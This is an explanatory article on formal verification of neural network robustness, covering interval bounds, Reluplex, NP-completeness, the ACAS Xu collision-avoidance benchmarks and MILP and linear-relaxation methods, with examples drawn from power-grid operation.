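# Formal verification of neural network robustness and its use in critical infrastructure models

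## What a robustness proof says about a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network uses mathematical proof to show that its output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region. If the output can break those limits, verification can produce an input that makes it do so. The field applies formal methods, the techniques computer scientists use to prove statements about programs and circuits, to neural networks, which are trained rather than written line by line. Most of the work concerns robustness, or whether a small change to an input can change the network's answer.

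Interest in such proofs comes from fields where a wrong answer can do serious harm, such as running the electric grid. A grid operator has to know whether an operating point, meaning one combination of generator settings and loads, could lead to a blackout. Conventional tools can assess only a few scenarios at a time, while a neural network can assess thousands. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) therefore proposes using a neural network to pick out the few critical cases, which the operator would then study by conventional means. The article also describes networks that estimate the cheapest generator settings, forecast demand and the output of wind turbines and solar panels, or predict how the grid's frequency moves after a line fails. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, adds another use, real-time recommendations to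 control-room staff. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners abroad, covers the systems that run essential public services in general and lists efficiency, better decisions and lower costs among the possible benefits.

An operator cannot decide whether to rely on such a network from test accuracy alone, because accuracy is an average and the operator is concerned with the exceptions. If a screening network classifies a dangerous operating point as safe, engineers will not study that point further. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed to be the first verification framework for power systems. They wrote that being unable to anticipate what a neural network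 will do is a major barrier to using one in a power system.

### A fixed function, and how small changes upset it

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, in one direction and without loops. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants known as biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. Liu, Strong and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), write layer $i$ as

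$$z_i = \sigma_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i),$$

where $z_{i-1}$ is the output of the layer before, $W_i$ holds the weights and $b_i$ the biases. For $\sigma$, designers very often choose the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A classifier has one output per class, and its decision is the class with the largest output.

Training sets a neural network's weights and biases. Once training stops, the network is a fixed function $f$ from input vectors to output vectors, and mathematical reasoning applies to it as it does to any other function.

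A neural network can be open to mathematical reasoning and still be hard to understand. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two small ReLU networks of identical shape. The weights of the first are all 0, 1 or −1, and a little algebra shows that it computes the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and it returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These outputs suggest that it approximates the same function, but three values cannot show how large the error gets on other inputs. Trained networks resemble the second one and can have millions of parameters, or billions in the largest cases.

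A network with two ReLU units is enough to show most of what follows:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1].$$

At the point (1, 0) both units give 1, so $y = 2$. At (0, 1) the left unit gives 1 and the right one gives 0, so $y = 1$. At (−1, 0) both give 0, so $y = 0$.

A finding about image classifiers turned robustness into a research problem. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation routine to look for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label. They found one for every sample on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They called these images adversarial examples, a term for inputs changed slightly from correctly handled ones so that the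 network gives a wrong output. The networks performed well by the usual measure. One, trained on handwritten digits, made no errors on its training images and had an error rate of 1.64% on the test set.

### Writing down what should hold

Nobody can prove that an image classifier is correct in the full sense, because nobody can write down in mathematics when a picture shows a dog. If someone could, as Bollig remarks, there would probably be no need for the network. Verification therefore works with narrower statements, called properties. A property has an input region $X$ and a condition on the output, and it claims

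$$\text{for all } x \in X, \quad f(x) \text{ satisfies the condition.}$$

A property has two parts, a restriction on the network's inputs and a restriction on its outputs. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls these the precondition and the postcondition. The property does not specify how the network computes the outputs from the inputs.

Local robustness is the property that researchers have studied most. Take a reference input $x_0$ whose correct class is $c$, and a distance $\varepsilon$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if

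$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \arg\max_j f_j(x) = c.$$

The double bars with the infinity sign denote the maximum norm, the largest change in any single input. Under this norm, every input may move up or down by as much as $\varepsilon$, independently and at the same time, so the region is a box centred on $x_0$. For a grid, that could mean that every load and generator setting differs from its reference value by at most $\varepsilon$, in whatever units the network takes. The norm is appealing partly because it gives linear constraints, which solvers handle well. Local robustness itself is appealing partly because it requires so little knowledge of the task. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for stating and checking richer properties, observes that local robustness remains well defined for images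 and text, where correct behaviour is often impossible to specify. The paper also complains that the field has stayed centred on local robustness for that reason.

Suppose the two-unit network is a toy alarm that is on when $y \ge 0.5$. At the reference point (0.5, 0), the output is 1, so the alarm is on. Every point in the box has $x_1 \ge 0.5 - \varepsilon$, and $y$ is never below $2x_1$, so the output in the box is at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. The alarm is therefore locally robust for every $\varepsilon$ up to 0.25. For larger $\varepsilon$ it is not, because the output at $(0.5 - \varepsilon, 0)$ is exactly $1 - 2\varepsilon$, which is below 0.5.

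A global property must hold over the whole range of valid inputs, with no reference point. An example is "for all $x_1$ and $x_2$ in [−1, 1], $y$ is at most 2.5". Such properties are easiest to state where each input has a physical meaning. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft standard, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, gives aircraft collision avoidance as an example, since an engineer can say which speeds and distances are possible. Saying which combinations of pixels form a possible photograph is much harder. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a network that predicts the motion of a pendulum. Whatever the pendulum's state, the predicted energy should never exceed the present energy.

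Extending robustness to the whole input range takes more than dropping the reference point. If any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other had to receive the same class, the network would have to put every input into one class, because steps of at most $\varepsilon$ connect any input to any other. Global robustness therefore needs a second tolerance, $\delta$, for how far the outputs may differ. The two-unit network meets such a condition, since $y$ moves by at most $2\varepsilon$ anywhere in the square if no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that such a condition relates several runs of the network to one another, while local robustness concerns one run at a time. A verifier has to reason about all the runs together, each with its own inputs.

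### The three answers of a verifier

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and answers in one of three ways. It may report a proof. It may return a counterexample, a concrete input that lies in the region and breaks the output condition. Or it may report "unknown", which includes running out of time. Most verifiers set about the task from the negative side, by asking whether any counterexample exists:

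$$\text{is there an } x \in X \text{ such that } f(x) \text{ violates the condition?}$$

A verifier proves a robustness property if it can rule out every possible violation (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026).

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to rule it out. It replaces every number in the network with a guaranteed lower and upper limit and calculates these limits layer by layer. The limits of a sum are the sums of the lower limits and of the upper limits. The lower limit of a difference is the first term's lower limit minus the second term's upper limit, and its upper limit is the first term's upper limit minus the second term's lower limit. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two limits of its input gives the limits of its output.

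On the two-unit network with both inputs in [−1, 1], this goes as follows:

| Quantity | Interval |
|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | [−2, 2] |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ | [0, 2] |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | [−2, 2] |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | [0, 2] |
| $y$ | [0, 4] |

So $y$ is at most 4, which is correct but twice the real maximum. The sum of two ReLU units always equals the largest of four quantities: zero, either unit's input alone, or both inputs added together. Here, those are 0, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and $2x_1$, and none of them can exceed 2 in the square. The bound is too high because interval arithmetic doesn't track how the units relate. The left unit reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$ and the right unit only when $x_2 = -1$, but the last step adds the two maximums as if they could occur together. Albarghouthi shows the same loss in a smaller network that adds $x$ to $-x$. The network always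 returns 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

Three claims about the network now get three different answers.

"$y$ is at most 4.5" is proved, since 4 is below 4.5.

The claim that $y$ is at most 1.5 is false, because running the network at (1, 0) gives $y = 2$. The interval bound's upper limit of 4 shows only that $y$ might exceed 1.5, and does not identify an input where it does.

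The claim "$y$ is at most 2.5" is true but undecided at this stage. The bound of 4 is too loose to prove it, and a search can't find a counterexample because none exists. Proving it requires a more precise method, such as linear bounds that track how units depend on the inputs, or a split into cases.

Using smaller regions reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. For the alarm at (0.5, 0), interval arithmetic gives a lower limit on $y$ of $1 - 4\varepsilon$, while the true minimum is $1 - 2\varepsilon$. It can therefore prove local robustness for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.125, but it cannot decide cases between 0.125 and the true limit of 0.25.

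A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound, at least with exact numbers, because its limits always contain the true values. It is not complete, as the claim about 2.5 shows. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Definitions of completeness vary a little. Liu and colleagues also require that every reported violation be real, while *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) requires only that the verifier recognise every true property as true. In practice, these differences matter less than the time a verifier needs. For hard properties, even complete verifiers often cannot reach a definite answer in a reasonable amount of computing time, according to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*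 (2026).

The field's annual competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, and none for "unknown", a crash or a timeout (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, they put the burden on the one that reports a violation and run its input through a fixed reference program to check whether the output breaks the condition. This rule makes sense because anyone with the network can check a counterexample by running it once. A bare report of "proved" cannot be checked this way, so a reader has to trust the verifier, whose arithmetic can suffer from rounding errors.

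### Why testing and sampling are not enough

A test set is a finite list of inputs with known correct answers, usually drawn from the same source as the training data. The share the network gets right estimates its accuracy on similar data but guarantees nothing about the inputs between those tested. The draft ISO/IEC standard makes a similar distinction, stating that statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but that proving it requires some form of formal analysis.

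Sampling more points makes missing a violation less likely but not impossible. For example, the claim that the two-unit network's output is at most 1.99 is false only in a thin strip along the edge where $x_1$ is close to 1, which covers about 0.25% of the square. A hundred points drawn uniformly at random have roughly a 78% chance of all missing the strip, and a thousand still have about an 8% chance. Drawing more points is practical with two inputs but quickly becomes impractical with hundreds. If a wrong output requires twenty particular inputs each to lie in the top tenth of its range, only about one random point in $10^{20}$ will reveal it.

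Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with changes chosen by optimisation on the same networks. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. One of their digit classifiers would have seemed robust to an engineer who tested it only with random noise. It had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the units were sigmoids (smooth curves between 0 and 1) rather than ReLUs. On pixels that run from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, while chosen changes with an average size of only 0.058 caused errors on all of them. Even noise of 0.3, about five times as large as the chosen changes, caused only 5% errors.

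According to an article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, researchers had been "naïvely hoping" that a large set of random samples could capture a network's behaviour over the whole input space.

A robustness proof covers every input within a region that someone has to choose, so it can rule out rare failures there that testing might miss. Testing, however, compares the network's answer with the correct one at each input tested, whereas most robustness proofs do so at only one reference point. Testing also works on networks of any size and can be run on the finished system, including its sensors and software.

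### What a proof leaves out

A robustness proof covers only inputs inside its region. A proof that the toy alarm stays on within 0.1 of (0.5, 0) does not cover (0.2, 0), where the alarm is off. According to the draft standard, guarantees for one test sample do not extend to other samples in the dataset. A network reported as "verified" on a thousand operating points therefore has guarantees only within a thousand small boxes around those points, and none for the space between the boxes.

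A robustness proof may also establish the wrong property. A network that answers "safe" to every input is perfectly robust at every safe operating point, for any $\varepsilon$, but it is useless. Near the true edge of a grid's safe region, a small change in load can make the grid insecure, so a good network should change its answer there. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore determine the true status of a nearby input with a different classification before they count it as an adversarial example. Albarghouthi and others argue that specification is harder than verification, and researchers still disagree about which properties are worth proving.

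The proof also does not cover sensor faults or the software between the sensors and the network, because it applies only to the numbers that reach the network. If a meter sticks at an old reading, the network can behave exactly as proved and still be wrong about the plant. Alberti and colleagues note that engineers commonly rescale inputs at run time, outside the network. A proof for inputs between −1 and 1 carries over to megawatts only if the rescaling is the one the proof assumed.

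Any change to the network ends the guarantee until someone repeats the proof. Retraining has this effect because it changes the weights, and so changes the function the network computes. Merging model files also changes what is verified. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a new version of the standard language for stating properties, describes a long-standing workaround for properties that involve several networks, in which researchers merged the model files into one before verification. The file they verified therefore differed from the files that would run in service. A proof can also lose its value when the network stays the same but the plant around it changes. The joint guidance from CISA and its partners lists process models that drift over time among the risks of AI in operational technology. The theorem remains true, but the region and limits that engineers chose may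 no longer match the equipment.

Engineers mostly embed neural networks in larger software that may have its own requirements and checks, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Bollig adds that a network used as a controller calls for statements about time, for instance that a variable soon falls back below a critical threshold after crossing it. A bound on a single output does not establish this, so the proof has to cover the network and the physical process together, step by step.

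## 2010 to 2017: the first exact proofs and an aircraft collision avoidance system

The earliest proofs covered networks that were very small by today's standards. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, verified one with six inputs and three hidden units. It predicted the position of an industrial robot arm's tip along one axis from the angles of the arm's six joints. The arm could move safely within 0.35 metres of the centre of its workspace, and all 141 training examples lay in that range. Pulina and Tacchella wanted to prove that no combination of joint angles would produce a prediction outside it.

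The hidden units were sigmoids, and exact reasoning about such curves is very hard. Pulina and Tacchella therefore enclosed the curve in a row of boxes of width $p$. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the curve rises by at most $p/4$ within a box. A solver then searched for joint angles at which the boxed network could break the limit. If none existed, the real network was safe too, because the boxed network's possible outputs include all of the real network's outputs. If the solver found such angles, the program ran the real network on them. If the real network also broke the limit, it was unsafe. Otherwise the boxes were too coarse, so the program divided $p$ by 1.1 and started again.

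The network failed the check when, after eight rounds and about two seconds, the program found joint angles that produced a prediction outside the 0.35-metre limit. The tightest limit the program proved was 0.575 metres, about 64% wider than the 0.35 metres wanted, although the network's typical error on unseen examples was only 2.4 centimetres. Starting with finer boxes was impractical because the solving time rose too fast. For a limit of 0.65 metres, the solver needed 0.13 seconds with boxes of width 0.5, about 30 seconds with a width of 0.05, and about 27 hours with a width of 0.005.

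Pulina and Tacchella found that false alarms from the boxed network made good training data. After adding one to the training set, with the correct position from a simulator, they could prove a limit of 0.40 metres for the retrained network. For ten control networks, each retrained with one random example instead, they could prove limits of 0.47 to 0.60 metres. Adding a second false alarm lowered the limit to 0.355 metres. They warned that this does not always work, since after retraining on one more example they sometimes could no longer prove a bound they had proved before.

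Three years later, Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples, which made the question urgent for much larger networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. Researchers had gone further only by making strong assumptions. Some kept the input region so small that no ReLU could switch on or off inside it. Others checked a finite set of points and assumed that the network behaved correctly between them. Katz and colleagues wanted to verify the unmodified network over the whole region.

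### Why each ReLU doubles the cases

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. A plain satisfiability solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and searches for values that make it true. An SMT solver also accepts statements from a mathematical theory, such as the linear inequality $x_1 + x_2 \le 3$. One part of the solver picks a combination of statements that would make the formula true, and another part checks whether any numbers satisfy all of them.

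To verify a network, the user gives the solver the equations for every unit, the limits on the inputs, and the negation of the desired output condition, so any solution contains a counterexample.

The weights and biases are constants, so the weighted sums are linear and cause no trouble. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. A ReLU with input $z$ and output $r$ requires an "or":

$$(z \ge 0 \text{ and } r = z) \quad \text{or} \quad (z \le 0 \text{ and } r = 0).$$

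The unit is active on the left and inactive on the right. Once the solver has chosen a side for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain, which are easy to solve. But a network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of these choices.

The two-unit network from the previous section has four combinations, few enough to check by hand. Its output $y$ is $2x_1$ if both units are active, $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$ if only one is, and 0 if neither is. None of these can exceed 2 in the square, which proves that $y$ is at most 2.5, a claim that interval arithmetic left undecided. Checking every combination is infeasible for a network with 300 ReLUs, which has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ of them.

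### How Reluplex puts off splitting

The name Reluplex combines "ReLU" with "simplex", a standard method for solving linear constraints. Katz and colleagues use a version of simplex that gives every variable a provisional value and then corrects these values one at a time. Each equation gets an extra variable that measures the gap between its two sides and must be zero. If a variable is outside its limits, simplex moves it back and adjusts others to compensate, rearranging the equations where necessary in a step called a pivot. This can push another variable out of its limits, which simplex then corrects. The method stops with a solution when every variable is within its limits, or with a proof that no solution exists when a variable is outside its limits and no other variable has room to bring it back.

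Simplex cannot represent $r = \max(0, z)$, so Reluplex treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables that may temporarily violate this equation. It first brings every variable within its limits. Then it finds a ReLU whose input and output violate the equation and changes one of them to satisfy it. If that pushes another variable outside its limits, Reluplex goes back to correcting limits.

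Katz and colleagues work through a small example. The network has one input $x$, one hidden unit that receives $x$, another that receives $-x$, and an output $y$ that adds the two units. They ask whether some $x$ between 0 and 1 gives a $y$ between 0.5 and 1.

| Step | $x$ | First unit: input, output | Second unit: input, output | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with zeros; $y$ is too low | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
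| Raise $y$, and the first unit's output to match | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Repair the first ReLU by raising its input | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Raise $x$ to match that input | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| Lower the second unit's input to $-x$ | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

Every equation and both ReLUs now hold, so $x = 0.5$ is a solution. Reluplex found it without ever splitting the problem into cases.

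Repairs can also loop. After five repairs to the same ReLU, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by trial, Reluplex splits the problem into one version with the unit active and one with it inactive. It reports a proof only if neither version has a solution. In the worst case it splits on every ReLU, but this is rare because each split narrows the possible ranges of other variables. If the range of a ReLU's input becomes entirely positive, the unit is active in every remaining solution and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. When a branch ends in a contradiction, Reluplex also traces which split caused it, so it can sometimes undo several splits at once.

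The Reluplex paper compares its solver with five existing ones on eight queries about collision avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 answered none, while Yices and MathSAT answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three in about a second each but timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the test measured how quickly the tools find an example, not how quickly they prove that none exists, which is usually harder.

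Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete, but they could not guarantee the same for their program, which used floating-point arithmetic for speed and was therefore subject to rounding errors. The program measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. The researchers described these checks as a way to increase confidence and left guaranteed soundness for future work.

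### Verification is NP-complete

*Reluplex* also proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give such an algorithm for every problem in NP.

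The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. It starts from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, which asks whether any true-or-false values satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not C" becomes $1 - c$, and the whole clause becomes

$$1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - (a + b + (1 - c))\bigr).$$

This equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is, and a single ReLU can compute it. The network's output is the sum of these values over all $n$ clauses, so it reaches $n$ exactly when every clause is true. A fast method for deciding whether the output can reach $n$ would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

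This works only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, whereas a network also accepts values like 0.4. Katz and colleagues attached a small extra circuit to each input to exclude values in the middle. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that this circuit excluded nothing and replaced it with

$$z = \max\left(0, \tfrac{1}{2} - x\right) + \max\left(0, x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

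which is zero only at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. Requiring $z = 0$ for every input completes the proof. Katz and colleagues repaired the same flaw in a slightly different way in a longer version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange found another gap, in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the solution itself as the certificate, without showing that one with reasonably few digits always exists. Using a list of which ReLUs are active avoids this gap, because the list makes all the constraints linear and they can then be checked in polynomial time. The hardness therefore comes from the ReLUs alone. If their number stays below a fixed bound, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has.

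Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays hard even when the network has only one hidden layer and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, extends the result to networks that use only ReLU activations.

Unless P = NP, the theorem rules out any method that answers every such question in polynomial time. It does not show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. In a small input region, most ReLUs may never switch, which leaves few cases to check. Even networks built from logic puzzles can be manageable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, each turned into a network with one hidden layer by a method inspired by *Reluplex*. Three of the seven tools solved all 100, and the other four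 solved between 10 and 59. The formulas had at most 100 variables, which is small for a modern satisfiability solver.

No known method can prove every true property with a certificate as short as a counterexample, so a proof may have to record a very large number of cases.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex was tested mainly on a set of neural networks for avoiding mid-air collisions. Large commercial aircraft already carry a system called TCAS for this purpose. Its intended successor, ACAS X, takes its alerting rules from an optimisation that weighs collision risk against unnecessary alerts. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises left or right turns.

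When Katz and colleagues wrote their paper, ACAS Xu stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern that certified aircraft hardware might not have enough memory for it. To save memory, developers first tried approximating the table with a single neural network and then, to get answers faster, with an array of 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

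Each of the 45 networks covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

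Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for networks with continuous inputs, so they specified ten properties to prove instead.

Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Both fly at 960 feet per second or more, so they would meet in under a second. The property requires the network to output some advice other than "clear of conflict". It does not require the recommended turn to prevent the collision, and researchers later found collisions when they ran the networks in a loop with simulated aircraft.

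Property 8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right, on nearly the same heading, with 100 seconds left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. If the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat it or switch to "clear of conflict".

| Property, in brief | Networks | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
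| 2. Similar situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: advice is not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: advice is not "clear" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50.1 |
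| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | violated | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Altogether, Reluplex settled 166 of 171 cases, with 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples. Leaving out the timeouts, this took about ten days of computing.

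The counterexample to property 8 took eleven hours and 116,697 splits to find, and it exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. Property 2 was stricter than necessary. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they can keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away.

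Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs to one of the networks. At the first point, Reluplex found an adversarial example within a distance of 0.05 and proved that none exists within 0.025. The size of the region greatly affected how long verification took. At the fifth point, a proof for a distance of 0.01 took 6 seconds, and one for 0.1 took about four hours. They could prove global robustness only for small networks, because comparing two runs of the network doubles the number of ReLUs.

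### The same networks in 2025

The ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition used 186 instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. The set is slightly larger than the original because it includes the first four properties for all 45 networks. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, solved every instance, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. PyRAT solved 185 and CORA 183.

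At 116 seconds per instance, the whole set takes at most six hours, compared with ten days for the somewhat smaller set in 2017. The 186 instances also include the five cases on which Reluplex timed out. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since competitors could rent machines with a graphics processor or 64 processor cores. But nnenum used no graphics processor, and it proved some instances in under two seconds.

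Better algorithms therefore account for much of the gain. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools have converged on branch and bound, mostly run on graphics processors. This method splits a problem into cases and bounds the output in each. NeuralSAT combines such bounds with the structure of an SMT solver. Some researchers still build on Reluplex. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

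Three tools had perfect scores on the original benchmark, so it no longer separates the leading tools. Its networks are also small, with about 13,000 parameters each, while the largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million. Small networks can still be hard to verify. Another 2025 benchmark, Relusplitter, takes instances from ACAS Xu and three older image benchmarks and rewrites the networks so that they compute the same function but leave more ReLUs undecided. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of these instances, and no other competitor solved more than 35%.

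## 2017 to 2026: faster proofs by bounding a network's output

Reluplex searches for an input that breaks a property. Another way to verify a network is to compute an upper bound on its output over the input region. If that bound is within the limit set by the property, the property holds, even if the exact maximum is unknown. Most of the speed that verifiers have gained since 2017 comes from computing such bounds quickly and tightening them only where necessary.

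### One whole-number variable per ReLU

A mixed-integer linear programme (MILP) maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a ReLU exactly in this form. Suppose its input $z$ lies between known limits $l$ and $u$, with $l$ negative and $u$ positive. Its output $r$ then satisfies

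$$r \ge z, \qquad r \ge 0, \qquad r \le u\,a, \qquad r \le z - l(1 - a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $a = 1$, the fourth constraint becomes $r \le z$, which together with the first gives $r = z$, so the unit is active. If $a = 0$, the third becomes $r \le 0$, so $r = 0$ and the unit is inactive.

Many ReLUs do not need the variable $a$, because their limits show that they are always active or always inactive. These units are called stable, and only unstable units add cases. To find good limits, Tjeng and colleagues use interval arithmetic first, then solve a slower linear programme only for the units that are still unstable. On a classifier of handwritten digits trained to be robust, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. It took 7.8 seconds when they used linear programmes from the start, and 58 seconds when they calculated the limits for all possible images instead of the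 small region around the given one. For at least half the images, the full verifier had no cases left to explore after it calculated the limits.

The verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a network. It also handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, although a large share of these were stable within the small input regions, which greatly reduced the number of cases the solver had to consider. For one digit classifier, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exist for the rest.

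### Straight lines instead of a kink

A MILP solver obtains bounds by temporarily letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on $r$ then leave the most room where they are equal, at $a = (z - l)/(u - l)$, which gives

$$r \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

This is the straight line between the points $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$ on the ReLU's graph. Together with $r \ge 0$ and $r \ge z$, it encloses the graph in a triangle. Replacing exact constraints with looser linear ones in this way is called linear relaxation. Every true combination of input and output still satisfies the looser constraints, so the resulting bounds are sound.

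In the two-unit network from the start, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, both units have inputs between −2 and 2. Each output is therefore at most half its input plus 1, and

$$y \le \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The linear bound of 3 is tighter than the 4 from interval arithmetic because it keeps track of $x_2$, which raises one unit as it lowers the other and so cancels out. The true maximum is 2, so $y$ is always at most 2.5, but a bound of 3 is too loose to prove this.

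Branch and bound finishes the proof. It splits an undecided problem into cases, computes a new bound for each, and goes on splitting only the cases that remain undecided:

| Case | Linear bound on $y$ | Its maximum | "$y$ is at most 2.5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | $x_1 + 2$ | 3 | undecided |
| First unit off | $(x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1$ | 2 | proved |
| First unit on | $3x_1/2 + x_2/2 + 1$ | 3 | undecided |
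| First unit on, second off | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 | proved |
| Both units on | $2x_1$ | 2 | proved |

The proof needs three final cases, while checking every combination takes four. The difference is small here but grows quickly with the size of the network. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a bound that settles a case after ten splits covers $2^{290}$ combinations at once.

### Carrying bounds through many layers

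Solving a linear programme for every unit is too slow for large networks. Bound propagation avoids this by computing limits on each layer's values directly from those of earlier layers. One form comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary programs. Abstract interpretation replaces the set of values a program could produce with a simpler shape that contains them all, and works out how each instruction changes that shape.

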